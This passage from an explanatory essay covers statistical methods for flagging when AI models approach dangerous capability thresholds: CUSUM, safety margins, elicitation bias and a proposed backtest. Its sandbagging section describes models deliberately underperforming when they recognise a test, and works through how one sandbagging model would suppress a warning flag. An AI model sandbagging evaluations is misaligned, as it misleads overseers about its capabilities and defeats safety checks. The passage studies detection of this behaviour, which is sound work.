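Change detection applies the same idea to a series of models instead of a series of attempts. In the standard method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), the analyst updates a running total after each observation $x_i$. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to follow a model's reasoning, gives the formula:

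$$S_i = \max\left(0,\; S_{i-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_i)}{f_0(x_i)}\right)$$

Here $f_0$ is the probability of the observation if nothing has changed, and $f_1$ is its probability after the change. The total rises when $f_1$ is larger than $f_0$. It cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period does not delay a later alarm. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a level $h$.

In the invented example, each model should gain 2 points over the previous one at the old pace and 4 at the doubled pace. For simplicity, assume the measured gains vary independently with a standard deviation of 2. Each gain $x$ then adds $(x-3)/2$ to the total. Successive gains of 2, 4, 5 and 4 points give totals of 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0.

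With $h = 2$, a standard approximation gives an average of one false alarm for every 39 models at the old pace, and 4.4 models to detect a doubling of the pace. With $h = 4$, false alarms fall to one in about 340 models, but detection takes 8.3. At one model every two months, even $h = 2$ takes about nine months to detect the doubling, but at the doubled pace a model crosses the threshold in six. The procedure therefore flags on a probability, because waiting until the team is sure that the pace has changed would take too long.

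Ho and colleagues tested a faster but less reliable detector on simulated benchmark data. They fitted a line with one bend and flagged an acceleration if the later slope was steep enough compared with the earlier one. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubled pace within two to three months. But it also flagged an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the conditions. If the probability of an acceleration is initially 10%, an alarm with a 38% false-positive rate can raise it to at most 23%. That is enough to justify further tests, which is how Ho and colleagues suggest using the method. They recommend looking to sequential testing for something better. Their cut-off was a ratio of 2, so the 1.95-fold rise in the real data would not have counted.

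CUSUM can test other structural assumptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied it to the share of variation in four benchmarks that a single factor explained. The share peaked in early 2024 and then declined, a significant change (p = 0.004). A team that describes ability with one number could watch this share and add a second number if it kept falling. The analysis was retrospective, so it does not show how soon an alarm would have gone off.

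### Safety margins

Many developers use a safety margin instead of a probability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes margins measured in months or in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* set a target of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In the 2026 version, Google instead requires an assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model and may test more often if progress makes the margin inadequate.

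*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave an earlier version with similar wording only 10% for evaluation frequency, because that version did not specify the margin or what determines how often the tests run. The criticism is fair, since any margin depends on an assumed pace. The invented team needs eight months of warning, so its margin is 8 points at the old pace and 16 at the doubled pace. Adding 3.3 points for measurement error gives 11.3 and 19.3. With 12 points to go, the team is just outside the smaller margin and well inside the larger one.

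### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

All these calculations treat measurement error as random, but weak elicitation, a failure to draw out what a model can do, biases scores downward. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet with simple tools scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified. The best public agent built on the same model scored 62.2%.

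If weak elicitation lowers every score in the invented example by 5 points, the slope is still correct, but the threshold is 7 points away instead of 12. If scores rise by 1 point a month, the model crosses the threshold five months earlier than forecast. If the shortfall also grows by half a point each month, a true slope of 1.0 looks like 0.5. More attempts with the same set-up would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. A team that needs fewer runs elsewhere could use the spare ones to test the newest model with a stronger set-up, then correct the forecast by the difference in scores. Google says that outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than a company does when testing for them.

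A model may also underperform on purpose when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In the invented example, suppose only the newest of the four models does this and scores 5 points too low. The fitted slope falls from 2.0 to 1.25, and the probability of a doubled pace falls from 51% to under 4%, so the team would not raise a flag. The newest model's score has a large effect on the slope because it is at the end of the line, and a small sample has few other points to offset it.

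An item response model could reveal careless sandbagging, because an AI that fails easy tasks and passes hard ones does not fit the expected pattern. But an AI that consistently imitated a weaker one would fit the pattern and receive a lower ability score. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that needs only the sequence of scores. The test is derived from a simplified model of an agent that has to keep its total score below a safety limit.

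In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some to underperform on certain tests and others as decoys, and another team had to work out which was which. Exercises like this could measure how much underperformance a flag can tolerate. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recommends testing with a range of prompts instead of one fixed set-up. It also found that models sometimes said they would underperform on programming tasks but then wrote correct code, so those tasks may be harder to sandbag.

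According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), developers' safety arguments often assume that a model cannot cause harm with an ability it has not shown in tests, and that evaluators will see weaker forms of a dangerous ability before stronger ones. Fewer evaluation runs make both assumptions harder to check.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have compared flags with and without structural assumptions on successive real models, using the same number of runs. The nearest test is a simulation in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025). It assumes that time horizons double every seven months and tests a simulated model every three months from 2025 to 2030. The threshold is a time horizon of about two weeks. When the budget is too small for the full test, the evaluator drops the hardest tasks first.

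Bova compared two ways of estimating ability from the remaining tasks. One fits an S-shaped curve relating success to task length, as METR does, and the other adds up success rates weighted by difficulty. The curve detected the threshold crossing at about the right time even after large cuts to the evaluation budget, while the weighted score detected it late or not at all.

Task costs help explain why the curve did so well. Each doubling of task length roughly doubles the cost of a task, so the longest tasks use most of the budget, and halving the budget removes only about the last doubling of length. But once enough hard tasks are gone, the weighted score can no longer reach its cut-off, a problem that a careful team would notice and correct. The simulated models were also built to follow an S-shaped curve, so this test, like Lade and Gross's population test, measures how much an assumption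 helps when it is true.

Pimpale and colleagues backtested forecasts of real frontier models' scores. Forecasts from release dates alone had a typical error of 12.5 points, which fell to 8.2 with the best intermediate measure of general ability. But when they forecast from compute, adding one intermediate measure made the forecasts worse, raising the error from 11.9 points to 19.7. They did not vary the number of evaluation runs or set a flag, and an average error does not show whether a warning would have come in time.

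A direct test would combine Bova's measures with real models. The researchers would publish these choices before starting.

| Part of the test | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|
| Models | Successive frontier models from several developers, in order of release |
| Thresholds | Several levels for each of several abilities, including some that no model has reached |
| Methods | A trend fitted to the scores alone, a single structural assumption, and the same assumption with some weight on a change of pace |
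| Budget | The same number of runs for every method, including those used to calibrate the structural model |
| Flag | A set probability of crossing within a set time, such as 10% within eight months |
| Results | Lead time, the share of flags that no crossing follows in time, and the share of crossings without a timely flag |

Counting calibration runs matters because a structural model can seem to need few runs when someone else has already collected its data. The comparison itself need not require many new runs. Pilditch ran every planned trial and recorded when the rule would have stopped. Researchers could similarly replay stored results, giving each method only the results of runs it had selected and counting those runs against its total. They should use the same elicitation for all the methods, and a much stronger set-up on a sample of models to check for bias.

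The replay should include the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 and report the results before and after it separately. A method that assumes a steady pace could do well on average and still fail when a warning was most needed. But the researchers would already know about that change, as Epoch AI did when it chose its eight curves, so they would also have to apply the rules unchanged to models not yet released.

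The hardest part would be finding enough crossings. If one method catches 80% of them and another 60%, it takes about 80 independent crossings per method to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Testing both methods on the same crossings would reduce that number, but one large jump can cross several thresholds at once, and those crossings would not be independent. New frontier models also arrive slowly, so at first most of the evidence would have to come from the replay.
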